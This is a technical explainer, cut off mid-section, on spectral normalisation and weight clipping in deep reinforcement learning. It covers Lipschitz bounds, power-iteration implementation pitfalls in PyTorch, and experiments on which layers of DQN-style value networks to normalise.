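# Spectral normalisation and weight clipping in reinforcement learning: how they are applied, what they cost and what they protect against

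## What weight constraints do and why reinforcement learning uses them

Spectral normalisation and weight clipping limit the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by an estimate of the most that the layer can stretch any input. Weight clipping resets any weight outside a fixed interval to the nearest end of that interval after each training update. Applying either method to every layer limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input. Both methods come from research on image generation. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted them because training often becomes unstable, and much of that instability comes from how the agent gets its data.

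### How an agent learns from reward

An agent is a program that learns by acting. At each step it observes the state of its environment (such as the screen of a video game or the joint angles of a simulated robot), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The agent isn't told which action is right, and a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, so the agent has to take future rewards into account.

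The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its size. The value of an action a in a state s, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

Most tasks have far too many states to list in a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks. A value network predicts Q(s, a). Some agents, such as the deep Q-network (DQN) that learned to play many Atari games, have only this network and take the action with the highest predicted value. Other agents add a policy network that outputs the action itself, which suits a robot whose joints can move by any amount. In these actor-critic agents, the policy network is the actor and the value network it learns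 from is the critic.

The correct values are unknown too, so the value network has to learn from targets that the agent builds for itself. After one step the agent knows the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. For DQN the target is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Training moves the prediction Q(s, a) towards this target. Part of the target is the network's own prediction, and the name for this is bootstrapping. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the network predicts 50 for the best action in the next state. The target is then 1 + 49.5 = 50.5. If the prediction of 50 is 10 too high, the target is 9.9 too high, and nearly the whole error passes back to the earlier state.

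*Accounting for the Sequential Nature of States to Learn Features* (2022) explains that neural networks need a lot of data, so agents store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. DQN draws random batches from its last million steps. Because consecutive steps are very similar, drawing at random also makes each batch more varied. DQN computes the bootstrapped part of the target with an older copy of the network, which Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes as slowing down a moving target.

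### Why the data and the targets keep shifting

In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, the data and labels normally stay the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning both change. The policy determines which states the agent visits, so changing the policy changes the data. For example, an agent that gets better at a game reaches harder parts that it had not seen before. The targets, which take the place of labels, change because they are computed partly from the predictions of the network being trained. The replay buffer and the older copy of the network reduce these effects but do not remove them.

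Textbooks trace the worst outcome, in which predicted values diverge, to a combination of three ingredients: function approximation, which means that the same weights serve many states; bootstrapping; and off-policy learning, which is training on data from a policy other than the one being improved. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1997 that predicted values could diverge when off-policy learning is combined with a nonlinear function approximator such as a neural network, and Sutton and Barto later named the combination of all three ingredients the deadly triad. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the root cause is that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective function.

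The mechanism can be seen in a model with one weight, w, that predicts a value of w for a first state and 2w for a second. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. Training starts at w = 1 with γ = 0.99 and repeatedly uses the step from the first state to the second. The target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is always higher than the prediction w, so each update raises w, which raises the target again. With a step size of 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 50 updates w has passed 100. Training on the step after the second state, where the episode ends with no reward, would pull w back down, but off-policy data may contain too few of these steps.

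If w cannot exceed 2, the predictions stop at 2 and 4 instead of growing indefinitely. They are still wrong, since both correct values are zero. Limiting the weights can bound this kind of error, but it does not correct the learning rule that causes it.

Divergence is possible but not certain. DQN combines all three ingredients and still learned its games, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out. There is also evidence that changes to the network alone can help prevent divergence. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) report in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that layer normalisation (rescaling the signals inside a network) and weight decay (shrinking its weights a little at each update) together stabilise Baird's counterexample, a small problem known for making bootstrapped learning diverge. That result doesn't involve spectral normalisation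 or clipping, but it makes it plausible that they could also help.

### The Lipschitz constant and the spectral norm

Both methods limit the Lipschitz constant of a function f, written Lip(f). This is the smallest number such that a change of size d in the input never changes the output by more than Lip(f) times d, where size means ordinary straight-line length. For a differentiable function with a single output, Lip(f) equals the function's steepest slope, which is the largest length of its gradient with respect to the input.

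The Lipschitz constant of a single linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W. The layer multiplies its input by W and adds a fixed vector, which cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so only W affects the constant. The spectral norm, σ(W), is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, and it equals the largest singular value of W.

The layers then combine by multiplication. Take two inputs a distance d apart. After the first layer, the distance is at most σ(W₁)d. Next comes the activation function, a simple nonlinear function that acts on the layer's output. If it is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its own Lipschitz constant is at most 1, it cannot increase the distance. The second layer stretches what remains by at most σ(W₂), and so on to the last layer:

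Lip(f) ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₙ).

The right-hand side is a Lipschitz bound, a proven upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. From here on, L denotes such a bound. If every layer has a spectral norm of 1, then L = 1.

The condition on the activations is worth checking before relying on the formula. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the constants of common activations. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of exactly 1, and so does tanh. GELU's constant is about 1.13, so ten GELU activations in a row multiply the bound by more than three. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, raise the bound more. Luo and colleagues give the bound for such a block as 1 plus the constant of the part that the connection skips. Four blocks in sequence, each with its skipped part normalised to 1, therefore have a bound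 of 2⁴ = 16. The dot-product attention layers in transformers usually have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

### A two-layer example

The product can lie far above the true constant. Consider a small value network with two input numbers and two outputs, one predicted value for each of two actions, with ReLU between the layers:

| | First layer W₁ | Second layer W₂ |
|---|---|---|
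| Multiplies the first coordinate by | 4 | 1 |
| Multiplies the second coordinate by | 1 | 4 |
| Spectral norm | 4 | 4 |

The product bound is 4 × 4 = 16, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is 4. The first layer multiplies only the first coordinate by 4, and the second layer multiplies only the second coordinate by 4. Each output is therefore 4 times its input when the input is positive, and zero otherwise.

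The gap arises because the two layers stretch different directions. If the second layer also multiplied the first coordinate by 4 and left the second unchanged, the network would turn a change of 1 in the first input into a change of 16, and the bound would be exact. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show that in general the product equals the true constant only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, after the activation, with the direction the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions tend not to line up. In an idealised case, with random directions and one dominant direction per layer, they calculate that each activation lowers the constant by a factor of about π, which makes the product roughly 100 times too large for five linear layers. They present this figure as the best improvement one could hope for, so the gap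 in a real network is likely to be smaller.

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known efficient method works for every network. Tighter bounds exist, but the product is easy to compute. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular choice for large networks but warns that it can be overly conservative.

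Because of this gap, normalising every layer may reduce the network's range more than the bound suggests. In the example, spectral normalisation to a norm of 1 would divide both layers' weights by 4. The bound would fall to 1, as intended, but the true constant would fall from 4 to 0.25, making the network four times flatter than the limit required.

### The failures that the constraints are meant to prevent

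Exploding gradients are the failure most directly tied to the Lipschitz constant. The gradient gives the direction and size of each weight's adjustment, and training computes it by multiplying the slopes of successive layers. If twenty layers each double the signal, it becomes about a million times larger. In many actor-critic agents the chain of layers is especially long because it runs back through the critic before reaching the actor.

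Values are overestimated because the target uses the maximum predicted action value. Suppose four actions are all worth 10 and the network predicts 8, 9, 11 and 12. The average prediction is right, but the target uses 12, and bootstrapping spreads the excess to earlier states. Constraining the weights does not remove this bias, though it may limit how much the errors grow.

Plasticity loss is the decline in a network's ability to learn new things as training goes on. Klein and colleagues measure it as the difference in final error between an already trained network and a freshly initialised one after both are trained on the same new task. Large weights are one suspected cause, and the benchmark *Plasticine* (2025) lists limits on weight size among the effective remedies.

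Policy collapse is a fall in an agent's performance when training continues after it has learned a good policy. An agent with plasticity loss, by contrast, may keep its level of performance but stop improving. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024) links both failures to weights that grow without limit, because large weights are harder for further updates to change.

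These failures overlap. Klein and colleagues suggest a possible chain in which shifting data and large targets destabilise the gradients, unstable gradients enlarge the weights, and large weights cause further problems. If they are right, limiting the weights interrupts this chain in the middle. But many of the experiments show only associations between these steps, and a constraint that fixes one problem may not fix the others.

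### Attacks on observations and attacks on training

The failures above can happen without an attacker, but two other threats involve one. In an observation attack, the attacker waits until the agent is trained, then makes a small change to what it sees, such as slightly altering some pixels, to make it act badly. This does not change the agent's weights. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the observations, rewards or stored data that the agent learns from during training, so the agent ends up with different weights.

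A Lipschitz bound applies directly to the first threat. If a policy network has a Lipschitz constant of L = 2, a disturbance of size 0.1 in its input moves its output by at most 0.2, whichever disturbance the attacker chooses. Even a shift that small may matter, because a small error at one step can lead the agent into states where it makes larger ones. The bound gives no such guarantee against poisoning, because it compares two inputs to the same network, whereas poisoning produces a different network. The clean and poisoned networks can both satisfy L = 2 and still choose opposite actions in every state that matters.

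Some attacks, such as backdoors, act both during and after training. The attacker poisons the training so that the agent learns to respond to a pattern, called a trigger, with an action the attacker chose. After training, the attacker shows the agent that pattern. A large trigger can still work even if the agent's response to small changes is limited.

### From image generators to agents

Both constraints first appeared in work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. Training was notoriously unstable. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the discriminator's real-or-fake classification with a score and renamed the network a critic. The critic is trained to make the average score of real images exceed that of generated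 ones by as much as possible. Without a limit, it could widen this gap indefinitely by scaling up its scores. If the critic must be 1-Lipschitz, the widest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic by clipping each of its weights to the interval from −0.01 to 0.01 after every update. They called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint", but kept it because it was simple and already performed well. Later the same year, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, traced many of the remaining failures to clipping and proposed a penalty on the critic's gradient instead. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced spectral normalisation in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial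 Networks*. It divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm, which brings the largest singular value to 1 and keeps the ratios between the singular values. Power iteration approximates the norm with little computation.

Researchers already had a reason to think that such tools might carry over from GANs to reinforcement learning. Pfau and Vinyals had shown in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (2016) that a GAN is a modified actor-critic agent in an environment where the actor sets every pixel of an image. The environment then shows the critic either this image or a real one, at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real. In both settings, only the second network (the discriminator or critic) has access to outside information, whether real images or rewards. The first network (the generator or actor) learns only from the gradient that the second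 passes back. If the second network is very steep, or steep in the wrong places, the first receives huge or misleading updates.

Actor-critic methods resemble GANs only in part. A GAN's two networks work against each other, while an actor and a critic have complementary goals. A GAN also doesn't bootstrap, because its task has no next state whose value needs predicting. The success of weight constraints in GANs is therefore a reason to expect steadier gradients into an actor, but it is much weaker evidence about errors that compound through bootstrapping. DQN has no actor, so the comparison mostly doesn't apply to it.

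Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, applied spectral normalisation to actor-critic agents and drew explicitly on the parallel with GANs. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found it useful for DQN and related agents too, but argued that it helps mainly by changing how the weights update and that smoothness is secondary. In 2024, Elsayed and colleagues revived weight clipping to stop weights from growing, using an interval that depends on each layer's initial weights. Both methods serve a somewhat different purpose in reinforcement learning than they did in GANs, because the definition of Q(s, a) does not require a Lipschitz limit as the definition of the Wasserstein distance does.

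### Three questions for a practitioner

In an actor-critic agent, the designer has to choose which network's weights to constrain. A bound on the critic limits the gradients that reach the actor, whereas a bound on the actor limits how much a disturbed observation can change the action. If the agent has only a value network, the designer still has to choose which layers to constrain. Limiting one layer does not limit the whole network, because the weights in other layers can still grow.

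The next decision is how tightly to constrain the network. Correct values can change abruptly from one moment to the next. Gogianu and colleagues give the example of Pong, where the same action may be harmless at one step but lose the point at the next, when the ball is close to the paddle. If the constraint is too tight, the network's output cannot change sharply enough to represent such a jump. This lowers clean performance, the reward an agent earns when nothing disturbs its training or observations.

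Both answers depend on what the constraint is supposed to guard against. Limits on a few layers may be enough to make training steadier, and the user can judge them by the resulting rewards without computing L. Protection against disturbed observations requires a bound on the whole network that chooses the action, and the bound must be small enough to be useful against disturbances of the expected size. The bound offers no guarantee against poisoned data, so only tests with actual poisoning can show whether a constraint helps.

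## How to apply spectral normalisation to a layer

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) sorts the ways of limiting a Lipschitz constant into five families. Spectral normalisation belongs to the family that acts directly on the weights. It is still used, for example in an agent that proposes training steps for quantum neural networks (Luu, Luu and colleagues, 2026, *Modeling Quantum Neural Network Gradient With Reinforcement Learning*). The calculation takes a few lines of code, and PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, includes a ready-made version. The harder part is handling the details that can change what the layer computes or leave its norm above the intended limit.

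### The algorithm

A singular value decomposition gives the exact spectral norm, but running one for every layer at every update is slow. Miyato and colleagues estimate the norm by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn. Each multiplication turns the vector further towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. For each layer, the code stores a vector u of length 1, random at first, with one entry per output of the layer. Every forward pass during training then takes four steps:

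1. Multiply u by the transpose of W and rescale the result to length 1. Call it v.
2. Multiply v by W. The length of the result is the estimate of the spectral norm.
3. Rescale that result to length 1 and store it as the new u.
4. Divide W by the estimate and use the divided weights in the layer.

The optimiser keeps adjusting W itself, and the divided weights are a copy that each pass computes afresh.

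If W = diag(3, 1) and u starts as (1, 1)/√2, step 1 gives v = (3, 1)/√10. Multiplying v by W gives (9, 1)/√10, whose length, about 2.86, is the estimate of W's norm. The true norm is 3, so dividing W by the estimate leaves the layer with a norm of 3/2.86, or about 1.05. The second round starts from u = (9, 1)/√82, which points almost entirely along the first coordinate. It gives an estimate of 2.998, which brings the layer's norm down to 1.0006.

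One round per pass is usually enough because W changes little between updates, so the last u is a good starting point for the next round. When Miyato and colleagues measured the norms of their seven convolutional layers during training, most stayed within 0.05 of 1. Two layers were off by more than 0.1 at first and then settled.

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that an unfinished power iteration always underestimates the spectral norm, because the layer can't stretch any vector by more than that norm. Dividing the weights by this underestimate leaves the layer's spectral norm above its limit.

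The estimate can lag for several rounds after a sudden change in the weights. Suppose that after the two rounds above, W jumps to diag(3, 6). The true norm is now 6, but the next estimate is 3.003 because u still points along the first coordinate. Dividing by this estimate leaves the layer with a norm of 2, twice the limit, and the estimate needs five rounds to come within 1 percent of 6. Ordinary updates are much smaller than this jump, but a high learning rate makes the lag worse.

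### Dividing always or only above a limit

Miyato and colleagues always divide. A layer with a norm of 3 shrinks, and a layer with a norm of 0.5 doubles. Gouk and colleagues intervene only when the norm σ exceeds a chosen limit λ. After each update they replace W with

W / max(1, σ/λ),

which leaves W alone if σ is at most λ and otherwise brings its norm down to λ. They overwrite the stored weights, so the optimiser continues from the reduced ones.

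Gogianu and colleagues write the rule for their reinforcement learning agents as W / max(λ, ρ), where ρ is the estimated norm. With λ = 1, which they use in nearly all their experiments, this scales the weights exactly as Gouk's rule does. With any other limit the two formulas disagree, as the norms after each rule show for λ = 2:

| Norm before | Always divide | W / max(1, σ/2) | W / max(2, ρ) |
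|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last column never goes above 1, and it halves weights that were already small. Loosening the limit to 2 requires Gouk's version.

Always dividing W by its spectral norm also makes the layer insensitive to the scale of the stored weights. Multiplying W by 10 multiplies the norm by 10, so the divided weights stay the same. This insensitivity changes the effective learning rate. The conditional rule has the same effect only when the norm is above the limit.

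### What division does to the weaker directions

Dividing diag(3, 1) by 3 gives diag(1, 1/3). This brings the first coordinate within the limit, but it also shrinks the second, which was already within it, to a third. After five such layers, a signal along the second coordinate is (1/3)⁵ of its original size, or about 0.4 percent, whereas without the division it would have kept its full size. Gradients travelling back along that coordinate shrink by the same factor.

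In real networks the strongest directions of successive layers rarely line up, so a signal loses some of its size at almost every layer.

Gouk and colleagues showed how restrictive this can be by training networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units to fit a slow sine wave with a small, fast ripple on top. With λ = 1, the networks failed to fit even the slow wave, although its slope never exceeds 1 and is therefore within the bound. With larger limits, they fitted first the wave and then the ripple. Gouk and colleagues presume that the training process causes the failure. Shrinking the weaker directions probably contributes too.

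One alternative, orthonormal regularisation, pushes every singular value towards 1, which would turn diag(3, 1) into diag(1, 1). Miyato and colleagues compared it with spectral normalisation on image generation. Orthonormal regularisation did slightly better on one dataset after the same number of updates, but its results worsened as they widened the final layer. They attribute this to the network being forced to use directions that it should drop, so letting some singular values shrink may be useful. Cayley layers, which keep all singular values at 1 by construction, are more common in policies built to resist disturbed observations.

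### Gradients, biases and scale

The estimate depends on W, so the exact gradient has to account for how a change in W changes the number that divides it. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the divided weights. The formula of Miyato and colleagues for the gradient with respect to W is equivalent to

(G − c · uvᵀ) / σ,

where uvᵀ is the matrix whose entries are the products of the entries of u and v, and c is the sum of the products of matching entries in G and W/σ. The shortcut is a stop-gradient, which treats σ as a constant and leaves only G/σ.

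Suppose that W = diag(3, 1) and that the loss would fall equally fast if either diagonal entry of the divided weights rose, so G = diag(−1, −1). With a step size of 0.9, the stop-gradient version moves W to diag(3.3, 1.3) and the exact version moves it to diag(2.9, 1.3). The division then resets the first entry to 1 in both cases. The second entry rises from 0.33 to 0.39 with the stop-gradient version and to 0.45 with the exact version. Both versions move the second entry in the right direction, but the stop-gradient version uses part of its step to enlarge the first entry, which the division shrinks again.

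The difference may not matter much in practice. Gogianu and colleagues saw no loss in performance with the stop-gradient on a subset of Atari games. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.parametrizations* holds u and v constant but lets the gradient pass through the estimate, which amounts to the exact formula. Two implementations of spectral normalisation can therefore make different updates.

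Biases are left unchanged because they do not affect the Lipschitz constant. However, scaling the weights alone can change which neurons are active. For example, a neuron with a weight of 3, a bias of −2 and an input of 1 produces 3 − 2 = 1 before ReLU. Dividing the weight by 3 changes this to 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero. Adding spectral normalisation to a trained network can therefore make some neurons output zero, so it is safer to include it from the start of training.

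A bound of 1 is often too tight for a value network. Multiplying each divided matrix by the nth root of L, or the final output by L, gives n layers an overall bound of L. For L = 10 and three layers, the factor is about 2.15 per layer. In deep networks, even small factors multiply to very large bounds. Gouk and colleagues used λ = 4 in an image classifier of about 19 layers, and 4¹⁹ is roughly 275 billion. Accuracy still rose from 88.4 to 89.0 percent, but a bound of that size gives no useful protection against disturbed inputs. Miyato and colleagues tried a trainable scale for each layer, which improved their GANs. A trainable scale can grow during training, so it needs a cap if the bound is to hold.

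### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small kernel of weights across an image. Miyato and colleagues flatten this kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel, and PyTorch does the same. The matrix describes what the kernel does to a single patch, but the layer applies the kernel to overlapping patches across the whole image.

A 3×3 kernel with one input channel, one output channel and all nine weights equal to 1 flattens to a row of nine ones, which has a spectral norm of 3. On a large, uniformly grey image, each output pixel is the sum of nine equal pixels, so the layer multiplies the image by 9. Dividing the weights by 3 therefore leaves the layer with a true norm of about 3.

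When a 3×3 kernel moves one pixel at a time, each pixel belongs to at most nine patches, so the layer's true norm is at most √9 = 3 times the norm of the flattened kernel. The true norm is also never below the flattened norm, provided the kernel fits inside the image, so dividing by the flattened norm can leave the layer with a norm above 1. Five such layers could have a combined bound of 3⁵ = 243 instead of the expected 1.

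Gouk and colleagues compared the norm of the flattened kernel with the norm of the convolution itself on randomly chosen kernels, and found them very different every time. They instead run power iteration with the layer's own operations, replacing multiplication by W with a convolution and multiplication by its transpose with a transposed convolution. This gives the norm of the operation the layer performs, including its stride and padding. Gogianu and colleagues used the same method for their agents. The flattened version was good enough to stabilise GANs, so it may also be enough for steadier training, but it doesn't support a claim about L.

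### Target networks and evaluation mode

The target network, which computes the bootstrapped part of the targets, is either an older copy of the value network or a running average of its weights. PyTorch stores u and v as buffers, which are saved with the network but separate from its trainable parameters. Code that copies only the parameters therefore updates the target network's weights but not its u and v.

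In PyTorch, power iteration runs only in training mode, so a target network in evaluation mode does not update its vectors to match new weights. In the earlier example, if the target network receives diag(3, 6) while its vectors point along the first coordinate, it will estimate the norm as 3 on every pass, and its layer will keep a norm of 2.

Copying the buffers along with the parameters fixes this for an exact copy. For a running average, the code should average the weights, copy u and v, and then run a few rounds of power iteration on the averaged weights. Averaging u and v as well would make the estimate too low, because the average of two different unit vectors has a length below 1.

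Evaluation mode suits an agent that is only acting. PyTorch still divides the weights by an estimate of their spectral norm, computed from the current weights and the last stored vectors, but skips the power iteration that updates those vectors. After training, the user can store the divided weights as an ordinary layer. PyTorch's documentation page for *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.spectral_norm* warns that removing the constraint in training mode triggers one more iteration, so the network should be in evaluation mode first.

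### Errors that leave the bound false

None of the following mistakes produces an error message, and training may go well in spite of them.

| Mistake | Example | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate too low or out of date | diag(3, 6) keeps a norm of 2 | Compute the largest singular value of the divided weights |
| Flattened convolution kernel | A 3×3 kernel of ones keeps a norm of about 3 | Run power iteration with the real convolution until it converges |
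| Output layer left out | An output layer with a norm of 40 makes L = 40 | Multiply the norms of all layers, constrained or not |
| Skip connections ignored | Four blocks make L = 16 | Add 1 to the product of the norms inside each block, then multiply the blocks |
| Layer normalisation after the constrained layer | Features with a standard deviation of 0.01 allow a gain of 100 | Compute the singular values of the Jacobian across the constrained layer and the normalisation |

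One line of PyTorch can check a layer's spectral norm. In the documentation's example, a new layer with 20 inputs and 40 outputs has a norm of 1.0081 after normalisation, even though the function runs 15 rounds of power iteration when it is first added. Gouk and colleagues trained with one round per update, then iterated until the norms converged and found that some layers were above their limit of 4.

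A designer may leave a layer unnormalised on purpose. Bjorck and colleagues do not normalise the first and last layers because the network might need to represent very large values. Their networks also contain skip connections and layer normalisation, so normalising the intermediate layers does not give the whole network a Lipschitz bound of 1.

Layer normalisation can cancel the effect of spectral normalisation, because it subtracts the mean of a layer's features and divides them by their standard deviation. If spectral normalisation makes the features three times smaller, their standard deviation also becomes three times smaller, and the division restores their size. The constraint then affects the output only through the biases and the small constant added to the variance. Layer normalisation can also amplify changes in the features. When their standard deviation is 0.01, it can magnify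 a change by a factor of 100. If the constant is 10⁻⁵, a common choice, the magnification is at most about 316 times the layer's largest learned scale parameter.

Gouk and colleagues include batch normalisation's learned scale and standard deviation in the constraint. In their comparisons, Miyato and colleagues removed the learned scales from both kinds of normalisation to avoid clearly violating the Lipschitz condition.

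The whole network can be checked using its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input at a given state, which automatic differentiation can compute. The Jacobian's largest singular value must not exceed L at any state. If it does at even one state, L was calculated incorrectly. Passing this test at thousands of states is reassuring but does not prove that the limit holds at the others.

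When a guarantee matters most, Gouk and colleagues recommend measuring the size of a change by the largest change in any one coordinate. The norm of a layer is then the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Code can compute this exactly without iterating, so there is no risk of underestimating the norm. The resulting bound applies to changes measured this way, which suits attacks that may alter every pixel by a small amount.

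### Computing cost

Gogianu and colleagues count two extra matrix-vector products per constrained layer in each forward pass during training, and none when the agent is only acting. With their batch of 32 states, this adds about 2/32, or 6 percent, to the multiplications in that layer's forward pass. If the network stays in training mode while the agent chooses actions one state at a time, the layer's work triples, because each forward pass needs three products instead of one.

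Measurements also show that the added training time is modest. Gouk and colleagues expect typical networks to take a few percent longer to train. Miyato and colleagues found that on small images spectral normalisation took about 10 to 20 percent longer than weight normalisation, a simpler method that rescales each row of the matrix. On larger images it took almost the same time as training with no constraint, because the forward and backward passes accounted for most of the computation.

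## Choosing which layers of a value network to normalise

GAN researchers normalise every layer of a discriminator, and Gogianu and colleagues (2021) first did the same to DQN's value network. This reduced performance, but normalising a single layer instead raised it sharply, and designers of later value-based agents (agents without a separate policy network) adopted the idea. Which layer to choose depends partly on whether the gain comes from a smoother network or, as Gogianu and colleagues argue, from different weight updates.

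### One normalised layer on 54 Atari games

In their main experiments, Gogianu and colleagues normalised only the layer before the output in two agents, DQN and C51, and kept every other setting from the baseline. DQN predicts a single value for each action, while C51 predicts how likely each of 51 possible values is. The DQN agent used Adam, an optimiser that sets the step for each weight from running averages of that weight's gradients. Scores are human-normalised, so 0 matches random play and 100 matches a human player.

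| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with Adam | 358 | 119 |
| DQN with Adam, one layer normalised | 720 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 182 |
| C51, one layer normalised | 1073 | 248 |
| Rainbow, published scores | 855 | 227 |

Rainbow combines C51 with several other improvements, such as replaying the steps with the largest prediction errors more often. Normalised C51 used none of them and still beat Rainbow's published scores by 218 points. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the C51 baseline scored 779 in this study and only 523 in the Rainbow paper. That 256-point gap is larger than normalised C51's lead over Rainbow. The comparisons between agents with and without normalisation are more reliable because they use the same code.

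A few games can dominate a mean of this kind. If one game's score rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the mean over 54 games rises by 167. But the medians also rose, by 49 percent for DQN and 36 percent for C51. Normalisation lowered the score in only 3 of the 54 games for DQN and 11 for C51.

Normalising one of the two layers further back also improved DQN, though by less. Gogianu and colleagues recommend normalising the layer with the most weights. In the standard DQN network, the layer before the output has about 1.6 million of the 1.7 million weights.

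The optimiser also mattered. With RMSProp, which the original DQN used, normalising the same layer raised the mean only from 357 to 375 and the median from 103 to 105.

### Why normalising every layer hurts

Normalising every layer of these networks gives L = 1, but correct action values can change much faster than that, as in the Pong example. MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, shows the screen as a small grid of zeros and ones. Moving the paddle by one cell changes two entries, so the screens before and after the move are √2 (about 1.4) apart. Suppose the ball is about to reach the bottom row in Breakout, and the rest of the game is worth 14 if the paddle meets the ball and nothing if it misses by one cell. The network needs a slope of about 10 to represent this difference, but with L = 1 its two predictions can differ by at most 1.4.

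Trained agents use steep slopes. In Gogianu and colleagues' conference plots, the steepest slopes of their MinAtar agents range from roughly 25 to 200.

Long planning horizons make the problem worse. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (2022) examined the optimal value function of a toy problem while raising γ from 0.1 to 0.99. The values of neighbouring states became less alike, because each bootstrapped update adds more of the environment's complexity to the function. A limit that does no harm when γ is small may therefore be too tight at 0.99.

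The scale of the input also matters. Rosca, a co-author of the 2021 study, gives an example in a doctoral thesis, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023). In a small classification problem, a network with L = 1 fitted the data badly, but either raising L to 10 or enlarging the inputs fixed this. By the same logic, a limit of 1 is 255 times looser for an agent that receives pixel values from 0 to 255 than for one that receives them scaled from 0 to 1.

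These arguments strictly apply only when the output layer is normalised too. Without normalisation, its weights can grow until the network is as steep as the task requires. Yet agents also failed when Gogianu and colleagues normalised all the hidden layers but not the output layer. Training is the more likely obstacle in that case, because the normalised layers shrink the signal and the output layer's weights have to grow a lot to restore it.

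### Network depth and the number of normalised layers

Gogianu and colleagues varied both the size of the network and the choice of layers to normalise. They used MinAtar because repeating the full Atari benchmark so many times would have taken too much compute. They trained networks of three, four and five layers, each at four widths, with ten random seeds per setting. The last two layers were always linear and the others convolutional. They left out one of MinAtar's five games, Freeway, in which every agent did about equally well.

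Without normalisation, three-layer networks improved as they got wider, but deeper networks gained little from extra width or depth. Normalising one or two well-chosen layers improved the average score at every size. In five-layer networks, normalising more than half of the layers lowered the average score, and normalising the layers nearest the input could also lower it.

Loosening the limit on each layer's norm is an alternative to leaving some layers unnormalised. Gogianu and colleagues normalised all three layers of a test network and still got good results once they raised the limits, presumably with Gouk's version of the rule. They didn't pursue this because it takes more computation and adds a setting to tune for every layer.

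### Testing whether smoothness explains the gain

Normalising one layer does not limit the weights in the others, so Gogianu and colleagues measured whether it made networks smoother in practice. They trained 2,400 MinAtar agents across all twelve network sizes, with and without normalisation. They then ran the best saved version of each agent for 100,000 steps and recorded the steepest slope of its predicted action values with respect to the input.

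They then compared slopes with scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the results. A negative correlation means that flatter networks tended to score higher.

| Game | Correlation between slope and score |
|---|---|
| Asterix | −0.13 |
| Seaquest | −0.15 |
| Breakout | −0.20 |
| Space Invaders | −0.45 |

The link is weak in three games and moderate in the fourth. Normalisation also did not reliably flatten the network. All the normalised three-layer networks were flatter than the baseline, but the best normalised networks with four or five layers were about as steep as the baseline and still scored higher. According to Rosca's thesis, normalising the layer before the output flattened the network in about 75 percent of settings, ranging from 58 to 90 percent by game. Normalising a second layer as well flattened it further in only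 57 percent of settings.

The measurement does not correct for the scale of the values. An agent that earns twice as much reward has to predict values about twice as large, which roughly doubles the slopes of its value function even if the function keeps the same shape. This makes the value functions of good agents look steeper, which could hide part of a link between smoothness and performance.

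A second test avoids this problem. If smoothness caused the gain, other ways of smoothing the network should also help. Gogianu and colleagues added a gradient penalty, which penalises steep slopes at the states in the training data. They tried three versions with a wide range of strengths. The penalty usually lowered performance and at best made no difference.

### How normalisation changes the weight updates

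The alternative explanation starts from the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If a layer has a spectral norm of ρ, normalisation divides its weights by ρ. If the biases of that layer and all later layers are also divided by ρ, every signal from that layer onwards, including the network's output, is 1/ρ of its original size. In the earlier example of a neuron that normalisation switched off, dividing the bias of −2 by 3 as well gives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, a third of the original output.

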